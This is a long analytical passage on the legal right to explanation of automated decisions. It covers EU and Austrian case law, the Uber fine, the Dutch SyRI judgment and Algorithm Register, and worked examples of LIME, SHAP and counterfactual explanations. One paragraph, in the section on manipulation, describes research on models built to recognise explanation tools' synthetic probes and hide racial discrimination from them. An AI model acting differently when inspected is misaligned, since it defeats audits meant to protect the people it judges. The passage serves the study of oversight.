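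On a looser reading, paragraph 62 lets a lender explain a decision by changing one entry, running the model again and reporting whether the result changes. The lender can do this accurately without knowing what happens inside the network, and a regulator with access to the model can repeat the run.

Courts seem more likely to adopt the looser reading, because the Court tied the explanation closely to the person's ability to contest the decision and said that a counterfactual could suffice. But a counterfactual does not explain why the model treats a factor as it does or show whether the refusal was justified. The lender also chooses which change to report. "You would have been accepted at another address" gives an applicant much more to contest than "you would have been accepted if you were ten years older", and both may be true of the same model.

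### Austria after the judgment

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. No later ruling by the Vienna court in CK's case appears to have been published. Her case illustrates Edwards and Veale's argument well. When the Court of Justice answered, more than five years had passed since the final judgment in her favour, and she still had no proper explanation of why she was refused a contract costing 10 euros a month.

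Within two weeks of the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, that the answer must concern the individual's own case, and that it could fine companies that fell short (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It mentioned counterfactual information as something companies might provide. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, an Austrian court has since applied the judgment to another credit agency and required it to explain the procedures and principles it had actually used.

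On 11 June, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court later limited who can claim the right to an explanation (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and two years later he asked the credit agency for information. The lower court considered it sufficient that a poor score *could* lead the retailer to refuse payment by invoice or instalments automatically. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside because the right under Article 15(1)(h) requires a concrete automated decision that significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established that there was one.

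The agency had a fair point, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions described in Article 22. But it requires the information "at least in those cases", which suggests that the legislators saw those cases as a minimum. In practice the ruling reopens part of the gap that the SCHUFA judgment had closed. The man needs to show how the retailer used his score, and the records of that are held by the retailer. Someone who wants to understand her score before she applies for anything cannot use this right.

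PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that, on the same day, the court held that the macroeconomic statistics an agency feeds into its scoring algorithm are not in themselves personal data. A person therefore cannot obtain them by asking for a copy of her data. She would have to argue that they are part of the "logic involved", which again requires her to prove that there was a concrete decision.

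### A separate right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a right that avoids some of these obstacles. Article 18(8) of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which takes effect through national laws, applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The processing does not have to be the sole basis of the decision, so the right still applies if an employee approves the software's result.

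The borrower can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her own view and, unlike an applicant under Regulation B, request a review of the assessment and the decision. The lender must give the explanation itself, so if it buys scores from an agency, it will need enough information from the agency to explain them.

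Like the judgment, the directive does not specify how anyone is to verify the explanation. It also would not have helped CK, because it excludes contracts for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments as she receives them, such as an ordinary phone contract. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a further right to explanation for certain high-risk systems.

### The fine against Uber

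Uber received the largest penalty so far for automated decisions. In 2020 a French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took charge because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) confirms that the case ended in a fine of 824,990,000 euros. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and the Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in those decisions. Their effect was significant enough for Article 22 because a driver with a blocked account cannot work.

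In its decision of 17 August 2026, the Dutch regulator also faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. Uber said it would appeal, so the finding is not final. A spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) said Uber's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions.

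The case depended on whether a human took part in the decisions, and it does little to settle how good an explanation must be. The authorities examined how Uber made these decisions across its platform, which a single driver could not have done because he would have seen only his own blocked account. However, six years passed between the complaint and the fine.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

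On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, objected that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi 2026).

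The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states meet, must both approve the change. In February 2026, the Council received a revised draft, its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the EDRi network welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22. In June, two Parliament committees published a joint draft that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

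The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the Parliament were still to come. The original wording of Article 22 stays in force until the two institutions adopt a common text.

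## The SyRI judgment and the Dutch register of government algorithms

The GDPR's right to an explanation helps only people who know or suspect that a computer has assessed them. For several years, the Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to search linked records for signs of benefit and tax fraud. The law did not require it to tell the people whose records it searched. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. It found the use of SyRI insufficiently transparent and verifiable. The government now runs a public register in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use.

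### How SyRI worked

The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), describes how SyRI worked. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts, pensions and education, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data outside them. A data agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the linked records through a risk model. It then decoded the records of anyone the model had flagged and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate, who decided which cases deserved investigation. The Minister issued a risk report for each of those cases.

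A risk report did not establish that someone had committed fraud, and an authority could not impose a penalty based on the report alone. But the government could keep the report for up to two years and share it with the police and prosecutors at their request, without ever telling the person concerned that it existed. People could ask whether the register of risk reports contained their name, but they might have no reason to ask. The only notice the law required was an announcement in the Government Gazette that a project was starting.

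According to the State, the risk model gave points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for rarer ones, and flagged cases whose total reached a cut-off. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples, such as a bank balance that had grown exponentially in a year, or several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood combined with several newly registered vehicles. The State called the model a simple decision tree. If that was accurate, SyRI was about as complicated as an American lender's scorecard, and anyone with the list of indicators and points could have worked out their own score by hand.

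### What the State kept secret

The State did not disclose the risk model, its indicators or the data used in any particular project, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. This is a reasonable concern for some indicators. An earlier Dutch project, for example, compared the water consumption of people on social assistance with their declared living situation, and someone who knows about such a check can leave a tap running. The argument is weaker for facts that people cannot easily change, and it is not a reason to withhold the model from a court.

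The court did not see it either. The State gave the court no objectively verifiable information, so the court could not establish whether SyRI was the simple decision tree the State described or the self-learning system the claimants suspected. The court relied on what ministers had told parliament and assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed the government to start using it.

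SyRI was therefore a black box because the government kept it secret, and possibly for no other reason. Better methods for explaining complicated models would not have helped the people it flagged.

### The privacy test and the demand for verifiability

The claimants were civil society groups, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, joined by a trade union federation. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A state may interfere with that right only if the interference has a legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society.

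| Question | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Did SyRI interfere with private life? | Yes, and both sides agreed on this |
| Was the legal basis clear enough? | Left open |
| Did the law have a legitimate aim? | Yes, the country's economic wellbeing |
| Was there a pressing social need? | Yes; the State cited 153 million euros in social security fraud and 0.5 to 1 billion in welfare fraud |
| Did the law strike a fair balance? | No |

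The claimants argued that the SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court saw nothing in the European case law that required a state to demonstrate effectiveness in advance.

SyRI failed on the last question mostly because the law did not indicate which facts could justify a suspicion of fraud, what kind of algorithm the model used or how the inspectorate had validated it. Nobody outside the government could therefore verify how the decision tree came about or what steps it contained. The court reasoned that someone with a risk report could hardly defend herself against it, and that someone without one could not know whether the government had processed her data on correct grounds.

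In paragraph 6.91, the court gave a further reason for transparency "in the interest of verifiability": a risk model can discriminate without anyone intending it. The State had confirmed that it used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court did not consider this unlawful in itself, but it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigration background. Because it could not see the indicators, it could not assess whether the government had neutralised that risk. The analysts' check for errors did not reassure the court, because their method was also secret.

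For the Hague court, verifiability meant that someone other than the operator could test the operator's claims about a system. The court treated the lack of any way to do this as a defect in the law. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not give people a way to test the explanation they receive.

In paragraph 6.95, the court found that the law fell short because it provided neither insight into the model nor "further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight". A model kept secret from the public might therefore be lawful if, for example, an independent body examined it first. SyRI had no such examination. Each participating body judged for itself whether a project needed its data. The steering group that advised the Minister consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The State had assessed the privacy risks once, before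 the GDPR applied, and did not repeat the assessment for individual projects, although the court knew of only five since the law took effect.

### What the claimants won

The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding on the successful claimants and the people whose interests they promote. Privacy First, one of the claimants, points out that the judgment is final because the State did not appeal. Several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

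The judgment does not give individuals a right to an explanation. The court reviewed a law and the system it authorised, and left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. It declared the claims of two private individuals inadmissible because they could not point to any concrete sign that their own data had been in SyRI. Such signs were hard to find because the government had no duty to tell people that their data had been used.

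The court did not ban risk models either. In paragraph 6.102, it said that using risk profiles is not in itself contrary to Article 8, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which authorities had exchanged a limited set of data and justified their profiles with objective criteria.

The court also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models from two projects. It said the claimants could seek disclosure in the administrative courts, and it did not think the unlawfulness of the legislation created a duty to disclose. The claimants had defeated SyRI largely because of its secrecy, but they still did not learn from the judgment what the indicators were.

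A later statute, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, comes closer to making verifiability a general rule. It covers designated partnerships that analyse shared data, such as one that traces criminal assets. According to Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), these partnerships must publicly explain the patterns and indicators, or other logic, behind their analyses. A human must assess whether each result was produced carefully. The Act also prohibits algorithms whose outcomes nobody can trace and verify, which would exclude many neural networks, however accurate.

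### What an authority must disclose when someone appeals

People who receive a formal decision, such as a tax assessment or a permit, have more legal recourse than people who are the subject of a risk report. Dutch administrative courts hear appeals against individual decisions, while challenges to a statute or to the use of a system go to the civil courts, which heard the SyRI case. Verboeket and Van den Brink trace the main disclosure rules to two rulings on AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves.

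In the first ruling, from 2017, the Council of State, the highest general administrative court, held that an authority must disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind such a decision. It must do so fully, promptly and on its own initiative. The second ruling, from 2018, limited this duty. The authority must make clear which choices it made about the data entered for the specific project, but it has to provide the software's standard data only if a party needs them for an appeal. That party should specify which data she needs if she can. A month later, the Supreme Court held that electronically recorded data relevant to a case count as case documents, which the authority must give to the other party and the court unless it has compelling reasons for confidentiality.

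An expert who has the inputs and assumptions could repeat the calculation and look for errors, which a reason code or a counterfactual does not make possible. The rules are less useful to someone who does not know which standard data to ask for. They also developed around decisions that a person can appeal, but SyRI produced grounds for an investigation, and a person might never receive a decision to appeal.

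### The register and its entries

While the SyRI case was under way, a larger scandal was developing at the Dutch tax administration, which wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that algorithms were central to identifying people as potential fraudsters. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In early 2022, partly in response to a parliamentary motion, the government launched the national Algorithm Register.

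Public bodies write the entries themselves and place each algorithm in one of three categories: high-risk AI systems as defined in the EU's AI Act; other "impactful" algorithms, such as those that select people for checks; and all the rest. They also indicate whether they have carried out an impact assessment, for example on data protection or human rights. No statute requires registration, but ministries promised to register at least their high-risk systems by the end of 2025.

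The register has grown quickly. It contained 675 descriptions at the start of 2025, and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 on 5 June 2026, up from 1,421 in April. By then 513 organisations had joined. Coverage varied widely between cities. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

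Three of the systems in the register illustrate how much a citizen can get out of an entry:

- **Reoffending by young sex offenders.** The Child Protection Board has registered a system that predicts this risk. A parent can learn that the system exists and ask whether the board used it on her son. The entry describes the system in general, so it cannot tell her his score or what raised it.
- **CATCH.** The police use this system for facial recognition. A suspect can find out that the police compare faces by computer, but to dispute an identification he would need the record of his own match.
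- **Young people and drug crime in Utrecht.** The city's algorithm is meant to give insight into the backgrounds of young people who are suspected of drug crime or at risk of involvement. A councillor can use the entry to ask why the city wants this. A teenager cannot tell from it whether his own data are included.

In each case the entry gives people a reason to ask further questions, but they need other rights to get answers about themselves, such as the right to request access under the GDPR or to see the case documents in an appeal. The entry is also not guaranteed to be accurate, because the body that uses the algorithm writes the description.

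### How much is missing

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (October 2024) reported that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems, and that only 5% of those systems were in the register. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of the systems. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

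The 5% figure makes the register look worse than it was. The government objected in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, that not every AI system has to be registered. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments and only 120 were in regular use, and most of those 120 did not directly affect citizens or businesses. A fairer measure would be the share of systems in regular use that directly affect citizens or businesses and are in the register.

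In July 2025, the justice and asylum ministries reported in *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2025) that they had identified 32 systems that government policy required them to register. They also had 32 systems in the register, but only 14 were on both lists, so the equal totals did not mean that registration was complete. The other 18 entries were for algorithms that the ministries did not have to publish, while 18 impactful or high-risk systems were still missing. The ministries planned to add those by the end of the year.

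The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found a similar pattern across government. Its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) compares the register with an inventory that ministries had made for the AI Act. The inventory listed 370 algorithms, while the register contained 199 from ministries and their agencies in the summer of 2025 and 232 at the end of the year. Nearly 20% of all the entries that public bodies added or changed between June and December concerned secure email or anonymising documents, and only 15% concerned municipalities' core tasks in welfare and care.

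The authority rated progress on registration as insufficient and called for registration to become a legal duty soon. It repeated its concern publicly on 16 March 2026, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). The register has grown by more than 100 descriptions since the end of 2025, but the total does not show whether these describe algorithms used for fraud checks or for email.

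### Amsterdam's open experiment

Amsterdam went much further than a register entry with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications for closer investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs, so that staff can see what raised a score. It also gave unusual access to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that spent eight months running its own tests on the model and on data about what happened to the people it flagged. Because the outcome data were personal, the city ran the newsroom's tests on city computers and returned only aggregate results.

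The model produced biased results in testing, and the city revised it. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases, including one against women, remained when the city tried the revised model on real applications, and that the city then abandoned the system.

Smart Check shows that a readable model can still be unfair. A reader can see from its formula that a certain fact adds points, but not how often that fact leads to false suspicion of women compared with men. Finding that out requires comparing the model's flags with the results for many people. A register entry could have described the model's design accurately without revealing the problem.

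Lighthouse Reports' arrangement with the city also offers an answer to the usual conflict between privacy and outside scrutiny. Outsiders design the tests and the public body runs them, so it doesn't have to share personal records. But the outsiders have to trust the body to run the tests honestly, which an auditor with direct access would not have to do.

Amsterdam's openness did not lead to a system the city could use, but it let people outside government examine the city's claim to have built a fair one, which they could not do for SyRI.

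### Whether the register helps people challenge algorithms

Defenders of the register base their case mainly on democratic control rather than individual complaints. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) argued that algorithms increasingly take over officials' discretion, which gives the developers of those systems influence over public decisions. Democratic control therefore requires seeing which algorithms the government uses, since a city council cannot question a system it has never heard of. The interior ministry adds that regulators, researchers and other public bodies increasingly use the register too (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)*, 2025).

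The criticism of the register partly supports this argument. The data protection authority could point to the gap between 370 and 232 algorithms only because it could compare the inventory with a public list, which did not exist before 2022.

A more serious problem is that public bodies may have little of substance to put in an entry. The tax administration uses more than a hundred models to select cases, such as which tax returns to check. When the data protection authority investigated them in 2025, it found that staff had based many of the selection criteria on general experience, or had not recorded their reasons at all. For some models it was unclear whether a human was involved, and only a small share had undergone a privacy assessment. Publishing a description of such a model would not supply the missing justification; at most, it might lead the official filling in the form to notice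 the gap.

The government decided in September 2025 not to make registration a legal duty yet. It preferred to develop standards that independent auditors can check, and it asked the central government's audit service to examine the quality and completeness of the entries. The data protection authority has the better argument on completeness, because many important systems were still missing from the register after three years of promises. But a legal duty on its own would mainly produce more unchecked descriptions. An audit that compares the entries with the actual systems would do more for verifiability as the SyRI court understood it.

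The justice ministry also allows exceptions where publication would harm criminal investigations or other important interests. It decides case by case what it can share, and the organisation keeps an internal record of the rest. The State defended SyRI's secrecy on similar grounds. In 2020 the court found that SyRI lacked an independent check, which an internal record does not provide.

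## Feature scores and counterfactuals used as legal explanations

Amsterdam's staff could see what raised a Smart Check score because the model added up a separate contribution from each input. A bank that uses a large neural network to refuse loans has to rely on post-hoc explanation instead. The best-known methods are LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and counterfactual explanations (2017).

From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research agency, funded work on explainable AI, which aimed to build systems that users could understand and know when to trust. DARPA mainly had in mind people who work with a system, such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles. These users want the explanation to be right, and they can compare it with what the system does next. By contrast, an applicant refused by a company gets one explanation, from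 that company, and cannot rerun the model to check it.

Researchers have since worked more on inventing explanation methods than on defining what those methods should achieve. The position paper *Position* (2026) used a language model to sort papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of the 617 papers on explainability, 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of what an explanation should do.

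### One refusal, explained in three ways

Suppose a bank's model looks at only two factors, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 50.

| Income | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 60 | Approved |
| Low | Normal | 50 | Approved |
| Normal | High | 50 | Approved |
| Low | High | 20 | Refused |

The average applicant scores 60. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points, and so does high debt alone, but the two together lower it by 40. An applicant with both therefore scores 20, and the bank refuses her. An ordinary scorecard would subtract 10 points for each factor and give her 40. The extra 20-point loss comes from the combination, so it is not obvious which factor to blame for it.

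LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin developed, builds a simple imitation of the model that is meant to hold near one applicant. It generates artificial applicants by altering her data, runs the model on each of them, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Artificial applicants who resemble her count for more. If f is the bank's model and g the imitation, LIME looks for the g that makes this total as small as possible:

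Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z stands for each artificial applicant in turn, π(z) is larger when z is more like the real applicant, and Ω(g) penalizes g for using many factors. The weights in g are the explanation.

The example has only four possible applicants. If LIME weights all four equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 65 and subtracts 20 for low income and 20 for high debt. It predicts 65, 45, 45 and 25, while the true scores are 60, 50, 50 and 20. If LIME instead gives no weight to the average applicant because that applicant is too unlike the refused one, the best-fitting sum subtracts 30 for each factor and matches the other three scores exactly. Whoever runs LIME chooses how wide the neighborhood is, and that choice changes the explanation even though the model stays the same.

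SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. The Shapley value of factor i, out of n factors, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's own values and the rest have reference values, here the average applicant's. One starts with the average applicant, switches the factors to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes when factor i is switched. The formula averages this change over all possible orders.

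Two factors can be added in two orders. If income goes first, it lowers the score by 10 points, from 60 to 50, and debt then lowers it by 30, from 50 to 20. In the other order, debt lowers the score by 10 points and income by 30. Each factor's average effect is −20, and the two values add up to −40, the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. With twenty factors there are more than a million sets to evaluate, and many versions of SHAP therefore estimate the values from a sample.

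The choice of reference group affects the feature scores here, as it did for American reason codes. If the bank compares the applicant with people who have normal income and high debt, who score 50, then income gets −30 and debt gets 0, because her debt is the same as theirs.

Counterfactual explanations came from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Two of the three had just argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, and they offered the method as something companies could provide without opening the black box. It searches for an altered applicant x′ who reaches the target score t and differs as little as possible from the real applicant x, by minimizing:

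λ · (f(x′) − t)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes changing the data. The search raises λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to t. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the factors, each divided by how much that factor typically varies among applicants.

In the example, restoring either income or debt to normal brings the score to 50, and the bank approves. The distance measure d determines which change counts as smaller. Suppose the applicant earns 10,000 euros too little and owes 6,000 euros too much, and that income typically varies by 20,000 euros and debt by 4,000. Dividing each change by its typical variation gives a distance of 0.5 for income and 1.5 for debt, so the method selects the increase in income. If d is measured in plain euros, the method selects the reduction in debt instead.

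### What the applicant would conclude

The Shapley values and the counterfactual are both correct, but they can lead an applicant to different conclusions. Paying off her debt would raise her score from 20 to 50. If she reads that high debt lowered her score by 20 points, though, she will probably conclude that paying it off would bring her only to 40, which is still a refusal, and that she has to improve her income as well. The 20 points is an average over the two orders in which debt and income can be added, and debt doesn't change the score by 20 points in either order.

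The counterfactual gives the applicant better advice than the feature scores do, but it explains the decision less accurately. She may well conclude from "you would have been approved with normal debt" that her income was fine, although it counted against her exactly as much as her debt did. She also doesn't learn that, with normal debt, she would qualify with no margin.

Neither explanation shows whether the bank was allowed to decide this way. Suppose the model treats her income as low because it discounts the part that comes from public assistance, which American law forbids. The Shapley value would still be −20, and the counterfactual would still be a higher income. The explanations also don't show whether the bank had any evidence that the two problems together are four times as bad as one of them, which someone would have to check in the repayment records.

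Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that a counterfactual can reveal that a model discriminates by age. But the lender still chooses which counterfactual to send.

### Manipulation and disagreement

LIME and the common versions of SHAP run the model on artificial applicants, some of whom could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed how a company could exploit this. They built models that detected artificial records and used a harmless factor for them, but based decisions about real people on a protected characteristic such as race. On data about reoffending, crime and credit, the explanations mostly attributed the decisions to the harmless factor, even though the models still discriminated against real people. A regulator could still catch such a company by comparing outcomes for different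 groups, because the trick does not change the decisions about real people.

Honest users also have trouble, because the methods often contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in 2022, most of whom had encountered such conflicts in their own work. They found that practitioners tend to settle them with improvised rules of thumb. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) confirm that there is no established way to resolve these conflicts. They suggest running several methods as a check, since agreement is some sign of correctness. It is a weak sign in the two-factor case, where SHAP and one version of LIME both give −20 and would mislead the applicant in the same way.

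Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's purposes. Most people who ask for an explanation under the law are in a dispute, or may soon be in one, with the company that provides it. The company picks the method, its settings and the reference group, and the methods leave so much open that it can choose the explanation that suits it best without saying anything false. Writing for Machine Learning for Science (2022), the researchers added that the law does not specify what an explanation has to achieve, so there is no standard for showing that one is inadequate.

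The bank in the example could do this easily. It could send the applicant the two Shapley values if it would prefer that she not reapply, or the counterfactual if it wants her business.

She also could not detect a deliberately false explanation. The French researchers Le Merrer and Trédan proved that someone who receives a single explanation from a remote system cannot tell whether it is true. They compared the system to a nightclub bouncer who has orders to turn away people of color but can tell each of them that they wore the wrong shoes (AlgorithmWatch, *“Explainable AI” doesn't work for online services*). The Vienna court's expert asked for 100 comparison scores because a single explanation could not be verified on its own.

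Later work has confirmed and sharpened this criticism. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study found that scores like LIME's and SHAP's carry information about a model only if the model is simple enough. If the model is too complicated, the scores are compatible with almost any behavior near the input being explained.

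Günther and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, show how a correct counterfactual can mislead. A bank tells a 32-year-old with 4,000 dollars in her account that she would get the loan with 14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that more than 14,000 would also be enough and that her being 34 and earning more makes no difference. Neither assumption necessarily holds for a model such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The model may approve her with 14,000 dollars but refuse her with 15,000, and she couldn't tell this from the explanation.

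Their remedy is an "explanation card" on which the provider must state the limits of its advice. In an example using German credit data, the card tells an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It adds that this works as long as she has more than 100 marks in savings and does not open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependent might change the result.

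The card would help her plan. It also shows that opening a checking account could lead the bank to refuse her the loan, which is odd and which she might want to question. The bank still writes the card, so the conflict of interest remains. But a promise to approve anyone like her with more than 100 marks is much easier to test than a score of −20. A regulator with access to the model can check the promise on a few hundred cases.

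### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's main argument against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions is that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. LIME's sum, for example, predicted 45 for an applicant whom the bank would have given 50.

The computer scientist Shrisha Rao proved a general version of this in 2025. *The Explainability Trilemma*, from the newsletter The Burden of Proof, reports that any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on some inputs, and that regulation can guarantee any two of unrestricted models, simple explanations and a low error rate, but not all three. In the newsletter's view, the EU's AI Act is written as if it could guarantee them all.

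The same newsletter points out that the theorem guarantees only that a disagreement exists, and it may occur only on inputs that never arise, such as a physically impossible retinal scan. An explanation could therefore be accurate for every applicant the bank will see, but someone has to check that it is, and check again when the applicants change.

A second reply is that simplified explanations can be good ones. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a car whose engine died because the driver forgot to press the clutch. That explanation is true, though it leaves out the physics and chemistry. The example answers the claim that an explanation must be complete. It answers Rudin's worry about applicants less well, because the driver can test the explanation by pressing the clutch next time, while the applicant has to trust the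 bank.

Rudin also argues that black boxes are often no more accurate than simple models. In the best-known example, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use and whose formula is secret. A defendant who saw those rules would know immediately that his sex counted against him and could ask a judge whether that is legal.

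In the bank example, Rudin's solution is to give the applicant the four-row table. The applicant could then see, without Shapley values, that the combination of factors led to her rejection and that changing either one would be enough to reverse it. This works less well as the number of factors grows. If twenty factors all interact, the table has over a million rows and is no more readable than a neural network. Readable models usually avoid this by limiting how factors combine, which makes them less accurate if the combinations matter.

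Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that some philosophers of science think a model's track record on suitable test data establishes its reliability, whether or not anyone can interpret it. That record may be enough for a bank deciding whether to buy the model, but it does not help the bank give reasons for a particular refusal. Huang and Grote add that models that do well in tests often fail later because conditions change or because they rely on a misleading pattern in the data.

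### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people contest decisions, and suggested counterfactuals as one way to do this. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the popular explanation methods cannot show that a decision was mistaken, which is what a person contesting it most needs.

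They begin by separating two kinds of mistake. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is a mistake by its own aims. Because the bank can't know who will repay, it lends to people whose probability of repayment, given their data, is above some threshold. It makes the second kind of mistake when its model gets that probability wrong and puts an applicant on the wrong side of the threshold.

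Suppose a counterfactual shows that the bank refused one applicant but would have approved another who is nearly identical. If people this similar deserve the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual combined with a correct intuition of this sort shows only that the model makes a mistake about the applicant or someone similar to her, and they give an example in which refusing her was right.

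LIME supports even weaker conclusions. Suppose it reports that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. If that is as absurd as it seems, and LIME approximates the model closely enough, then the model misestimates the probability for some similar application, but that error may not change any decision. A third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same answer, and it too can show only that the model decides some similar application wrongly. These conclusions all assume that the person's intuition is correct, and often it isn't. For instance, very high incomes can go with irregular self-employment, so a model may be right to mark them down.

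Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would do better:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and different choices produce models that are about equally accurate but judge some people differently. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 35 would approve the applicant while 65 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the 100 are wrong about her, so a bank that picked its model at random had at least a 35% chance of misjudging her.
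- **Wrong data.** If the applicant can prove that her real income is higher than the bank recorded, and the model approves her with the right figure, the bank has to either change the decision or disown its model.
- **Evidence that the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce her drafts and notes, and a professor who sees them should drop the accusation, however well the software works in general.

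The first kind is the most original and the hardest to use. It requires the bank to train many models it does not intend to deploy, and the bank could argue that 65 refusals out of 100 support its decision. The other two are much older than machine learning. Courts and complaints departments already consider corrected facts and new evidence, and an applicant can offer both without LIME or SHAP if she knows what data the bank used.

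Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately judge the bank by its own standards, so they leave out the case in which those standards are unlawful. A model might use a protected characteristic and predict repayment very accurately. By their definitions the refusal could be correct, yet a counterfactual that reveals the characteristic would be excellent evidence that it was discriminatory. So although they find that feature scores and counterfactuals cannot establish error, these methods can sometimes establish discrimination if the company discloses the right explanation.

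Huang and Grote also conclude that counterfactuals are poor grounds for contesting a decision, because they are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. They propose giving the applicant a limited number of queries to the model so that she can test her own changes. Freiesleben and colleagues want something similar so that people can check for wrong data. In the bank example, three queries would be enough. If she corrected her income alone, her debt alone and then both, she would get scores of 50, 50 and 60, which together with her original score of 20 would complete the table.

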